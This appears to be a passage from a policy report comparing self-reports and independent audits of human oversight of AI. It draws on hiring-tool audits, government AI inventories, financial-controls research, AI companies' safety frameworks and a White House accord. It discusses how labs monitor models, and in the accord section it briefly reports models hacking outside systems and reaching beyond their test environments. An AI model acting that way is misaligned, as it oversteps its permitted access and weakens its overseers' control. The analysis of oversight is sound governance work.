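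In 2020, as GAO notes, the SEC extended the exemption to companies with more publicly held shares but annual revenue under $100 million. It has now proposed relying even more on self-reports. Its *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), which was open for comment until 20 July, would require only the largest companies to obtain an attestation. The SEC estimates that 26.7 percent of all registered companies would be newly exempt, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. The Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR’s Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* reports that the same change would exempt about 60 percent of the companies that now need an attestation. The Center represents the audit profession, which would lose the fees for that work.

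These results apply only partly to human oversight of AI. Financial auditors have common standards, long experience and a regulator that inspects their work, so an early AI audit may well be less reliable than theirs. But most self-reports about AI oversight are also weaker than a 404(a) report, because no executive has to sign them and they share no common definition of a serious weakness. An audit therefore has more room to improve on them.

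### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group by dividing the share of its members that the tool selects by the share for the most-selected group. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

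*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, tested how many audit reports and notices a job applicant could find. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report.

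The other 253 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, some may have posted the report where nobody could find it, and others may have decided the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

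Employers can reach that view because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score equally with other factors would need no audit, even if another employer using the same software could need one. Whether an audit takes place therefore depends on the employer's own account of its human oversight, and Wright and colleagues note that the law provides no formal way to challenge that account.

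Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall short of that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer had removed a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

Withholding a bad audit can cost an employer less than publishing it. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a discrimination case worth far more.

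If each employer commissions only one audit, withholding unfavourable audits makes the tools as a group look better than they are, but it doesn't make any published audit less reliable. Published audits do become less reliable if an employer can commission several and choose which to publish. If each hospital in the invented example could commission three independent audits and publish the best, a failing hospital would have a 66 percent chance of getting at least one favourable conclusion (1 − 0.7³), and the insurer's belief after reading it should be 70 percent, not 82. Readers therefore need to know how many audits an organisation commissioned, as well as what the published one found.

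The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, was also an unreliable checker. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency had examined the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32 companies.

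Both bodies were independent of the employers, so independence does not explain the gap. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. If such a reviewer finds almost nothing wrong, readers learn very little, because it would probably have found almost nothing even if there were problems.

The Comptroller also tested the complaints system by calling the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools. Operators misrouted 75 percent of the calls, which never reached the agency. This was a kind of seeded test, and its result casts doubt on any claim that few complaints meant few problems. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

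New York City's account of its own AI has similar gaps. In 2023 the state Comptroller criticised the city's governance of AI as incomplete and ad hoc. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that a follow-up found the city had only partly carried out the Comptroller's recommendations by April 2026. The city had set up a steering committee and begun to assess the risks of AI tools, but some of those assessments were voluntary. It still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report which tools they used. A city spokesperson said the latest annual list had a record number of tools. The increase might reflect better reporting or greater use of AI, but neither would show that the list is complete.

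### Inventories of AI in the US government

American federal agencies also have to list their uses of AI, and GAO has compared several of these lists with other evidence. Such a list is about the simplest self-report an organisation can make, since it mostly records what AI exists and what it is for.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers 23 civilian agencies, of which 20 reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 gave complete information about every use. The other 15 left gaps or made errors, such as not stating whether a system was still in development. Two listed items they later decided were not AI.

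The number of reported uses has grown quickly since then. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts 571 at 11 selected agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. As in New York, some of the growth may come from better records.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines the June 2025 internal AI inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes. The inventory listed 126 active uses, and more than a quarter of these entries did not state how the AI was supposed to benefit the agency. By reading documents and interviewing officials, the auditors also found that the inventory left out several AI tools that help build criminal cases.

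Other entries appeared late. The IRS had started 43 of its AI projects before it first published an inventory in August 2022 but did not list them internally until 2023 or later. In November 2022 it began work on a system to detect possible insider threats among staff and other users, but it did not list the system until June 2025. Officials said the definition of reportable AI kept changing and it took time to tell everyone about the rules. Even if the internal list had been accurate, the public would not have seen all of it, because the IRS had marked 65 of the 126 uses as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research.

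Self-reports can also fail without anyone hiding anything. In 2026 GAO found that the Small Business Administration had published its first inventory only that March, though the requirements date back to 2020. Officials could not work out why the agency hadn't published one earlier, because the responsible staff had left and there were too few records.

The comparisons differ in what they measured.

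| Self-report or first check | Later or outside check | What the checkers examined |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt companies state that their financial controls work | researchers estimate that 9.3% of these statements are wrong | whether financial controls work |
| City agency finds 1 problem at 32 employers | State Comptroller finds at least 17 potential problems | whether employers' published audits follow the law |
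| 20 federal agencies list their AI | GAO finds 15 lists incomplete or inaccurate | whether the lists are complete |
| The IRS lists 126 uses of AI | GAO finds tools missing and late entries | whether the list is complete |

None of these studies directly compares self-reports and audits on human oversight of AI. The AI cases all concern disclosure. An agency could accurately list every system while its staff approved every output without reading it, and the New York auditors measured bias in a tool's scores, not whether recruiters corrected them. The accounting research covers whether controls work, but only controls over financial reports.

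If agencies cannot reliably list their AI systems, they are unlikely to know how often people catch those systems' mistakes, which is much harder to find out. This gives some reason to expect self-reports about oversight to contain many errors. An auditor who starts from an incomplete list will also miss the overseers of every system left off it.

### What each method costs

An auditor's fee is the most visible difference in cost, but not always the largest.

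| Cost | Self-report | Third-party audit |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | none, unless the organisation hires consultants | the auditor's charges |
| Staff time | collecting data and writing | the same, plus finding files and answering questions |
| Secrets | the organisation decides what to reveal | outsiders see confidential files |
| Legal risk | a court may treat an admission as evidence | a bad finding may have the same effect |
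| Delay | usually days or weeks | weeks to years |
| False reassurance | frequent, but readers may already be sceptical | less frequent, but readers are more likely to rely on it |

The best cost figures again come from financial controls. Audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company first needed an attestation, according to GAO's analysis of a small sample. They had risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, when some companies asked their auditors for a trial run, and rose by $47,000 the year after. GAO used total fees because auditors seldom charge separately for the attestation, and it warns that the sample does not represent all companies.

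Companies also spend heavily on their own assessments. In a 2023 survey by Protiviti, a consulting firm, companies with a single location spent about $700,000 a year on internal compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and those with ten or more locations spent about $1.6 million. An older survey suggests that auditors' fees made up almost half of what audited companies spent on complying with Section 404 of the Act. A self-report based on real tests is therefore not cheap, though one written without any testing may seem so.

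The same is probably true of human oversight. Planting errors or having experts re-examine a sample of decisions is expensive whether the hospital or an auditor does it. A hospital that already tests its doctors would pay an auditor mainly to check the method and repeat part of the work. A hospital that has never tested them would have to pay for everything at once, and might attribute the whole cost to the audit.

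Small organisations feel these costs most. Larger companies pay more in total, but research GAO reviewed found that smaller ones pay more in proportion to their assets, because part of the work is the same at any size. One biotechnology company expected an attestation to double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. A small clinic that uses AI to read scans would have a similar problem, because an auditor would need to plant about as many errors there as at a large hospital to measure the share that doctors catch.

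Time and access are better guides to the cost of auditing frontier AI companies than financial auditors' fees. Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels that range from a few weeks' work to continuous checking, and suggest using the lower levels where a mistaken conclusion would do little harm. Bodkin and colleagues propose much smaller comprehension audits. In their planned pilot, each audit would take about 45 hours of auditors' time and 7 hours of staff time, not counting the work of arranging access.

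Developers that assess their own systems under the EU's AI Act don't pay an outside assessor, but they must still prepare the technical documents and run a quality-management system. Where the Act requires assessment by a notified body, the developer must pay for that assessment as well.

Delay makes an audit less useful even when its findings are right. GAO worked on its IRS report from April 2024 to March 2026. When the report came out, the inventory it examined was nine months old and the IRS had lost many of the staff who worked on AI. An organisation can report a change itself within days, although nobody outside will have checked the report.

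Audits expose more confidential information than self-reports do. An auditor checking how hospital staff oversee AI may need to read patient files, and an auditor of an AI company may learn about unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues consider the risk manageable, since companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they pay to attack their systems. Precautions such as keeping the files on the company's premises add to the cost and make it harder for a second auditor to repeat the work.

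The harm from false reassurance is the hardest to measure. In the invented example, 32 failing hospitals issue a favourable self-report and 12 receive a favourable audit. But a regulator may ignore self-reports and stop inspecting hospitals that pass an audit. The 12 wrong audits could then do more harm than the 32 wrong self-reports, even though audits are more reliable.

### When an audit is worth its price

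An audit is worth paying for only if its result could change a decision. Suppose the insurer would gain $1 million from a contract with one of the hospitals if oversight works and lose $2 million if it does not. At a 60 percent chance that oversight works, the insurer should expect to lose $200,000 by signing, so it should not sign. A favourable self-report raises the chance to 64 percent, but the insurer should still expect to lose about $79,000. The self-report cannot change the decision, so it is worth nothing to the insurer.

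If the audit is favourable, the insurer should sign, because it can expect to gain about $455,000. The chance of a favourable audit is 66 percent, so the audit is worth up to $300,000 to the insurer.

If bad oversight would cost $1 million instead of $2 million, the insurer would sign without any report. A report would then help only if it led the insurer not to sign.

| The insurer's loss if oversight fails | Decision without a report | Value of a self-report | Value of an audit |
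|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | sign | $50,000 | $220,000 |
| $2 million | do not sign | $0 | $300,000 |

In the first case, the insurer should settle for the self-report, which costs almost nothing, rather than pay $250,000 for an audit. In the second, the audit is worth its price. The audit's value also depends heavily on its quality. If auditors passed 66 percent of failing hospitals, as they did with companies that later corrected their accounts, an audit would be worth only about $12,000 to the insurer in the second case.

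These sums include only the insurer's money. Patients would bear much of the harm from a missed error, so an audit may be worth far more to them than to anyone deciding whether to pay for it. This is one argument for requiring audits by law instead of leaving the decision to buyers.

### The shortage of qualified auditors

Even organisations that want an audit may have trouble finding a competent auditor. Suppose auditing one hospital's oversight takes 200 hours and an auditor can spend 1,500 hours a year on this work. A country with 6,000 hospitals would need 800 full-time auditors to audit each hospital once a year, and more to audit banks, schools and other employers.

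Brundage and colleagues treat the supply of auditors as one of the four main obstacles to auditing frontier AI companies, and warn against expanding it so fast that quality suffers. They want an accreditation programme with several grades and specialities. Because few organisations have experts in AI evaluation, security and corporate governance, they also suggest that a lead auditor hire subcontractors for the parts it cannot do. They would give some legal protection to auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

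They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers and inspects the firms that audit listed companies in the US. Supervision should make audits more reliable, but it can take up the time of auditors, who are scarce. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing its controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the Board's growing demands. The Board's officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently.

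A lack of skilled people weakens self-reports as well. In fiscal year 2021, 71.5 percent of management reports disclosing ineffective controls cited a shortage of trained accounting staff, according to Audit Analytics. The IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time. An organisation that cannot keep enough people to run its AI will struggle to find people to test its overseers.

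Audits of most deployers require less unusual skills. For example, experienced radiologists can judge which scan reports were wrong, as long as someone on the team knows how to draw a sample and plant realistic errors. But radiologists are busy, and auditing takes them away from reading patients' scans.

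## When internal oversight is immature

An organisation may hire an auditor or report on itself before it has much oversight to test or describe. The maturity of that oversight is how far the organisation has defined, staffed and recorded it, so that it works the same way whoever is on duty.

The maturity of an organisation's oversight mainly affects whether anyone, inside or outside, can find out how well the overseers do their job. Immature oversight can still protect people. At a small clinic, one careful doctor might reread every scan that the software marks as normal and catch most of its errors, without a written procedure or notes on what she found. But the clinic could not prove this to anyone, and the protection would end when she left. Mature oversight can also fail. Cigna had named physicians, a written policy and a signature on each denial, yet its physicians reportedly spent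 about a second on each.

### Six signs of maturity

An outsider can look for these signs before testing a single overseer.

| Sign | What an outsider should find | Without it, a self-report … | Without it, an auditor … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named overseers | a current list of who watches each system, on each shift | leaves out systems that nobody watches | does not know whom to question or test |
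| Written criteria | rules for when to reject an output | counts failures differently from one team to the next | has no agreed standard for judging decisions |
| Complete records | every review, with its outcome and the reason | relies on memory | has no full set of cases to sample from |
| Escalation routes | a way to report problems, and a record of the replies | omits problems that never reached its writer | hears only what managers know |
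| Authority to stop a system | a person who can stop it, and the record of a drill | may describe a power that nobody has | has nothing to test |
| Internal audit | a unit separate from the teams it checks, which reports to the board | goes out without an independent check | has to start from nothing |

When an organisation's oversight is immature, its self-report often looks better than it should because it leaves out problems that nobody recorded. For example, a hospital that keeps no log of its AI's errors cannot report how many there were. Most of the federal agencies that GAO checked did not even have a complete and accurate list of the AI they use.

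Auditors need specific written criteria because vague promises are almost impossible to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares two versions of Google DeepMind's framework for managing severe risks. In the older version, the company said it "will" update its safety arguments for a model through further testing and new threat analysis. In the newer one, it "may" update them if it thinks this necessary. An auditor could have checked whether the company kept the older promise, but a company that never updated anything would not have broken the newer one. The older version also named three internal councils that reviewed the company's plans, while the newer one mentions only an "appropriate governance function", so an auditor reading it would not know whom to interview.

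An escalation route does little good if executives ignore the warnings that reach them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor can check whether warnings are acted on by tracing a few past ones from the employee who raised each to the decision that followed.

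### When records are missing

Suppose the bank's model recommended 10,000 loan refusals in six months, but the bank has review records for only 6,000 of them. The auditor examines all 6,000 and finds that a loan officer opened the applicant's file in 5,700 cases, or 95 percent. If officers opened none of the other 4,000 files, the true share is 57 percent. If they opened all of them, it is 97 percent. In general, if r is the share of cases with records, and s is the share of those cases in which the officer opened the file, the true share lies between

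rs and rs + (1 − r)

What the auditor can conclude depends on where the required minimum falls in relation to this range.

| Officers must open at least … | With a true share of 57% to 97%, the bank … | The auditor should … |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of files | passes even in the worst case | approve |
| 90% of files | may pass or fail | decline to conclude |
| 98% of files | fails even in the best case | report failure |

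To approve the bank against the 90 percent minimum, the auditor would need records for nearly 95 percent of the refusals, even if the officers still opened 95 percent of the recorded files. The missing cases may not resemble the recorded ones, because officers are most likely to skip the paperwork on their busiest days, when they are also most likely to leave files unopened.

An auditor who declines to reach a conclusion avoids making a claim without evidence, but this could reward an organisation for keeping poor records. The auditor can prevent this by including complete records in the criteria, so that a large gap counts as a failure. The absence of a required control is also enough evidence to report a failure, for example when the criteria require that someone at the bank can switch the model off and nobody can.

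Poor records limit what an auditor can learn about past oversight, but the auditor can still test current oversight. At the clinic, an auditor could plant 60 errors among the scans and find that the doctor catches 57. That is good evidence about this doctor in that month. Since the clinic has no written procedure, it is weak evidence about whoever replaces her, and the auditor should state which people and dates the conclusion covers.

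### Readiness reviews

An auditor who realises early that the evidence is missing can offer a readiness review instead. It lists what the organisation has to fix before an audit is worthwhile, with no opinion on whether its oversight works. At the bank, the reviewer might report that four in ten refusals have no record, that two branches define a wrong refusal differently, and that nobody reads the officers' complaints about the model.

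The bank then has to fix these problems and run the new arrangements long enough to leave evidence. If the review is in January and the bank finishes its fixes by the end of March, an auditor who needs six months of records can start testing in October. Until then, the bank can truthfully tell customers that an outside firm has reviewed its oversight, and some customers will think it passed an audit. The review should therefore state on its first page that it gives no opinion.

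The organisation will often ask the reviewer to help with the repairs, since the reviewer already knows what is wrong. A reviewer that helps is a poor choice for the later audit, because it would be judging its own work and a bad result would embarrass it as well as the bank. Even a scrupulous reviewer would tend to miss the same things again. If it designed a review screen and forgot to include the applicant's second income, it would probably not notice the omission when auditing the screen.

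A reviewer can safely point out that officers do not record their reasons, but goes too far by writing the form, setting the pass mark or training the officers. Commenting on the bank's draft falls in between, and is easier to defend if the reviewer says only whether an auditor could test a rule and leaves the wording to the bank.

Stelling and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem. They work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk and had helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write its safety framework. When they scored twelve companies' frameworks, G42 came third overall and first on external audit. They disclosed SaferAI's involvement and published their reasoning for every score, so readers can check for favouritism. But a framework written with a grader's help is likely to contain what that grader looks for, even if the scoring is fair.

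### Internal audit in AI companies' safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 percent means the framework does not mention the subject, and 100 percent means it meets the highest standard. The median framework scored 18 percent overall and 20 percent on governance. The table shows the results most relevant to oversight of the companies themselves.

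| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Anthropic and G42, 25%; seven companies, 0% |
| External audit | G42, 90% | Anthropic, 75%; OpenAI, 50% |
| A board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic, 25%; nine companies, 10% or less |
| An executive in charge of risk | Anthropic, 75% | three companies, 25%; eight companies, 0% |
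| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | none | all twelve, 0% |

Several of these companies promise more checking by outsiders than by their own independent staff. OpenAI scored 50 percent for external audit, mainly for outside checks of its security and safeguards, but 0 percent for internal audit. Anthropic scored well for its roughly yearly outside review, although that review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic held every required meeting without assessing whether the decisions were sound.

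The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. Large listed companies such as Amazon usually have internal auditors for their accounts, who may also examine AI even if the safety framework does not mention them. Companies can also do less than they promise. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying report that its framework had led readers to expect.

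A company that adopted the best governance provisions found among the twelve would have scored 75 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that most companies have not adopted practices that already exist, such as internal auditing, which banks and airlines have used for decades. This is more encouraging than their results on measuring AI risk, where nobody may yet know what good practice looks like.

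The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a partial update. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them. The grades cannot be compared with the earlier percentages, but the index also describes what each company's framework contains. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had revised their frameworks in April 2026, while OpenAI's and xAI's dated from 2025.

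| Company | Internal audit score, 2025 | Audit in the framework, June 2026 | The board's role in the framework, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | roughly yearly outside review of procedures | receives risk decisions; must approve some of them |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | none described | no board committee named |
| Meta | 0% | none described | oversees compliance; its power over releases is unclear |
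| OpenAI | 0% | outside audits of security | a committee can reverse decisions |
| xAI | 10% | none described | none described |

Meta's new framework mentions an internal governance function that periodically reviews how the company manages risk. This is close to internal audit, but the institute does not count it as such. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release against the wishes of senior executives. OpenAI has an expert group that advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, but the company's leaders can reject its advice.

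Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories agree to give someone, such as a head of internal audit, the job of telling the board whether the company's risk processes are adequate.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on the safety of frontier models. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

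1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

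This would be a large change for most of the signatories. Three of the five frameworks in the table above describe no audit, and Nvidia, the sixth company, scored 0 percent for internal audit in 2025. The internal team in the second layer resembles an internal audit unit if it is separate from the people who run the controls.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The table follows the White House statement as reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

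| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | adopt minimum standards that its controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | try to have independent board members meet and check whether it is keeping to the accord |

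The auditor's deadline therefore comes a month before the deadline for the standards an auditor would normally test against. Stan points out that the auditors have no binding date for finishing their work. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies also have no deadline for putting the safeguards fully into practice. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

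### Does the auditor arrive too early?

On 1 January an auditor at one of these companies might find a roadmap, a new internal team and no agreed minimum standards. If the standards take effect on 31 January, the company will not have the records to show whether its controls worked for six months until the end of July 2027. Meanwhile, it could tell customers and politicians that it has an external auditor. The board committee is also due to meet by 31 January, and will have little evidence beyond what the company's own teams tell it.

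A company with a month to write its standards may be tempted to ask its new auditor for help, and the wording of the December statement adds to that risk. Under the September accord, the external auditor assesses whether the company's internal controls work. But in the statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agree to form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which is the job of the internal controls. If the auditor does part of that job, someone else will have to audit that part.

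There is also a good case for the early date, because these companies already have logs, monitoring systems and known failures. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. An auditor who starts in January could record how many such incidents each company knows of, who found them and how long that took. Without this baseline, outsiders could not check a company's claim a year later that its oversight had greatly improved.

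The baseline also becomes less useful the longer a company waits. People already comment on much less of each code change than they did in 2024, so an auditor who starts in 2028 might take a very low level of human review as normal. Keeping logs is even more urgent, because a company can write its standards late but cannot recover records it has deleted or never kept. An early auditor can tell it which records to save. Outsiders have sometimes arrived too late. For example, OpenAI indicated to the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

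A baseline has to record how thoroughly the company was monitoring, as well as what it found. Suppose monitoring covers 20 percent of a company's AI agent runs in January and detects 10 incidents that month. A year later, it covers 80 percent of the same number of runs and detects 24. The count has more than doubled, but the rate of incidents among monitored runs has fallen by 40 percent. If an auditor recorded only the counts, the company would appear to have got worse.

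On balance, the early date is useful if the contract limits the auditor's initial work. The auditor should deliver a dated baseline to the board committee, list the records the company must keep, and give no opinion on whether the controls work until they have run for several months. The auditor may object that a draft standard is too vague to test, but should not rewrite it. The published commitments require none of this, so a company that wants only to meet the deadline can sign a contract on 31 December and leave the auditor with little to do.

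### Internal audit first, or outsiders from the start?

Under the accord's deadlines, the internal team and the external auditor start at the same time. An organisation could instead build its internal audit first and invite the external auditor once there is something to examine.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, makes the best-known case for internal audit in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He describes a unit that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. It could find risk practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture than they get from the executives whose work it audits, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett thinks AI companies should adopt this established practice rather than invent their own, although he does not claim that it would be enough. He accepts that internal audit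 slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on people who can recognise a bad practice.

Starting with internal audit is practical because internal auditors are there all year and can check reviews on a busy Friday night as well as during an announced visit. They can also correct a missing log within days. The outside auditor then has records to sample and earlier tests to repeat, which costs less than paying an outside firm to find that no records exist. Research on American accounting rules also supports starting internally, since some of the benefit of those rules seems to have come from making managers assess their own controls.

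But an organisation with weak oversight often has little desire to examine itself, and a policy of "internal audit first" gives it a respectable reason to keep outsiders away for years. Its internal auditors also depend on the company for their careers, and they may come to see a bad habit as normal, particularly if all their colleagues share it. OpenAI began to publish incidents systematically only after outside researchers had exposed one.

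The better order for internal and external audits depends partly on the organisation's size. A clinic with six doctors cannot support a separate audit unit, so it would do better to pay an outsider for a few days' readiness review, start keeping records, and later have someone plant errors among its scans. A large bank or AI company can afford both kinds of audit, and should bring in an outsider briefly at the start to record a baseline. Its internal auditors can then spend several months testing the controls and making sure staff keep records, before an outside firm audits that period.

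The outside firm should test some cases that the internal auditors have already checked and some they have not. If the firm finds far more problems than the internal auditors did in the cases both checked, the board will know that its internal auditors are missing problems. Problems that appear only in the unchecked cases suggest staff have learned which cases the internal auditors check.

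## Self-reports backed by the threat of an audit

A self-report can cover all of an organisation's AI systems. Audits are more credible, but auditors are scarce. To combine the two methods, the organisation makes a specific claim about its oversight, an executive signs it, and an outsider checks a random sample. Tax authorities do much the same when they ask everyone for a return and examine a few.

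If a country with 6,000 hospitals audited a tenth of them each year, it would need about 80 auditors instead of the 800 needed to audit them all. The other 5,400 hospitals would still have a reason to report honestly, provided they could not predict which hospitals would be audited and had something to lose from a false report.

### A claim that an outsider can check

Raji and colleagues warn that certificates based on vague criteria risk becoming "cheap talk". "Humans review all decisions" is too vague to check. The bank from the earlier examples could instead write:

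"From 1 January to 30 June 2026, our model recommended 10,000 loan refusals. In 9,840 cases, a loan officer with the power to approve the loan opened the applicant's file and recorded a reason before we decided. In the other 160, no officer did. Our review log has an entry for all 10,000."

| Part of the claim | Vague version | Rewritten version | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | "all decisions" | 10,000 refusals that the model recommended | count the refusals in the model's own output files |
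| Period | none | six months, with dates | draw cases from every month |
| Measure | "review" | an officer with authority opened the file and recorded a reason before the decision | compare timestamps and reasons with the files |
| Record | none | a log with one entry per refusal | extract the log directly from the bank's system |

The 160 exceptions make the claim more useful because they let the bank be precise while admitting that some things went wrong. If a bank claimed that its officers reviewed every case, one skipped file would make the statement false, so its lawyers would probably prefer a vaguer promise. An auditor who draws 59 of the 9,840 supposedly reviewed cases at random and finds no unopened file can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent are false entries.

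The bank has to sign before the auditor draws the sample, so that the bank can't tidy up only the chosen files. The claim covers only whether officers carried out their reviews. To cover whether they catch errors, the bank could add that it planted 300 wrong refusals over the six months and officers caught 246 of them, or 82 percent. The auditor could then plant some errors of its own and compare its results with the bank's.

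### When hiding a failure pays

A company that cares only about money will hide a failure if it gains more from hiding it than it expects to lose. If g is the gain, p the chance of detection and s the penalty, hiding pays when

g > p × s

Suppose a hospital's doctors have too little time to check its AI's recommendations, and hiring enough doctors would cost $300,000 a year. A regulator audits 20 percent of hospitals each year and fines a hospital $1 million if it finds that the hospital hid failing oversight. Its auditors recognise 70 percent of the failing hospitals they visit. The chance of detection is 14 percent (0.2 × 0.7), so the expected penalty is $140,000 a year, and the hospital can expect to save money by hiding the problem instead of hiring more doctors.

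The regulator could change this by raising the fine above $2.1 million or by auditing more than 43 percent of hospitals. It could also use better auditors, but even if they recognised every failing hospital they audited, the expected penalty would rise only to $200,000.

### A lower penalty for those who report themselves

A regulator can also set a lower penalty for a failure that an organisation reports itself. In Kaplow and Shavell's (1994) model, from *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, a violator reports if the reduced penalty is no more than the chance of detection multiplied by the full penalty. If the regulator sets the reduced penalty exactly at that level, a violator pays the same on average as without the discount, so the discount does not weaken deterrence.

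In the hospital example, the reduced penalty would be $140,000. Suppose there are 1,000 hospitals, oversight is failing at 200 of them, and all 200 know it.

| | No discount | Penalty of $140,000 for those who report |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that report themselves | 0 | 200 |
| Audits the regulator carries out | 200 | 160 |
| Failing hospitals it learns about | 28 | 200 |
| Total fines | $28 million | $28 million |

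The regulator saves 40 audits because it doesn't have to examine hospitals that have already confessed. Hospitals that dislike risk also benefit, since they pay a known sum instead of risking a much larger one. Kaplow and Shavell add that an early report can limit the harm, for example after a toxic spill.

In this example, the 160 audits would find nothing, because every failing hospital has come forward. If a government therefore stopped the audits to save money, the chance of detection would fall to zero and no hospital would have a financial reason to report.

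The model leaves out the cost of repairs, which can matter more than the fine. A regulator would normally order a hospital that reports a failure to hire the missing doctors, so reporting would cost the hospital $300,000 even if the regulator waived the fine. Hiding the failure would cost an expected $182,000, which is 14 percent of the fine and the repair together, so the hospital would save money by hiding it whatever the discount on the fine. Even with the fine waived, reporting would cost less only if the chance of detection exceeded 23 percent.

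Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why real violators stay silent. The discount may be too small, some violators underestimate the risk, and others know that nobody is likely to catch them. Some don't know they have broken a rule. The last reason is especially important for human oversight, because a hospital that has never tested its doctors may sincerely believe that they catch most errors.

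### Are the penalties in AI law large enough?

Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for a company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum for a later violation is $3 million, or a little over two days' revenue.

Suppose the company has promised that engineers will review every change its AI agents make to safety-critical code, but the engineers have stopped doing so. Admitting this would delay a new model and cost the company $10 million. Even if the company were certain to be caught hiding it, the fine alone would not make admitting it the cheaper option.

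The company may have much more to lose than the fine. If exposure would also cost it $25 million in cancelled contracts and $14 million in lawsuits, its total loss, including the fine, would be $40 million, and hiding would no longer be profitable once the chance of detection passed 25 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a reporting law with a small fine can still work if customers read the reports and care about them.

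However, customers and courts may punish a company that confesses as severely as one that is caught. If the company would lose the same $39 million in contracts and lawsuits after confessing, waiving a $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision. Similarly, American companies that admitted weak financial controls were more likely to be penalised when they later corrected their accounts.

Levi and colleagues note that Illinois can fine a large developer for failing to report a critical safety incident. The threat of a fine gives developers a reason not to stay silent, but it doesn't reduce the harm they may face from reporting, and it applies only to the narrow set of incidents the law defines.
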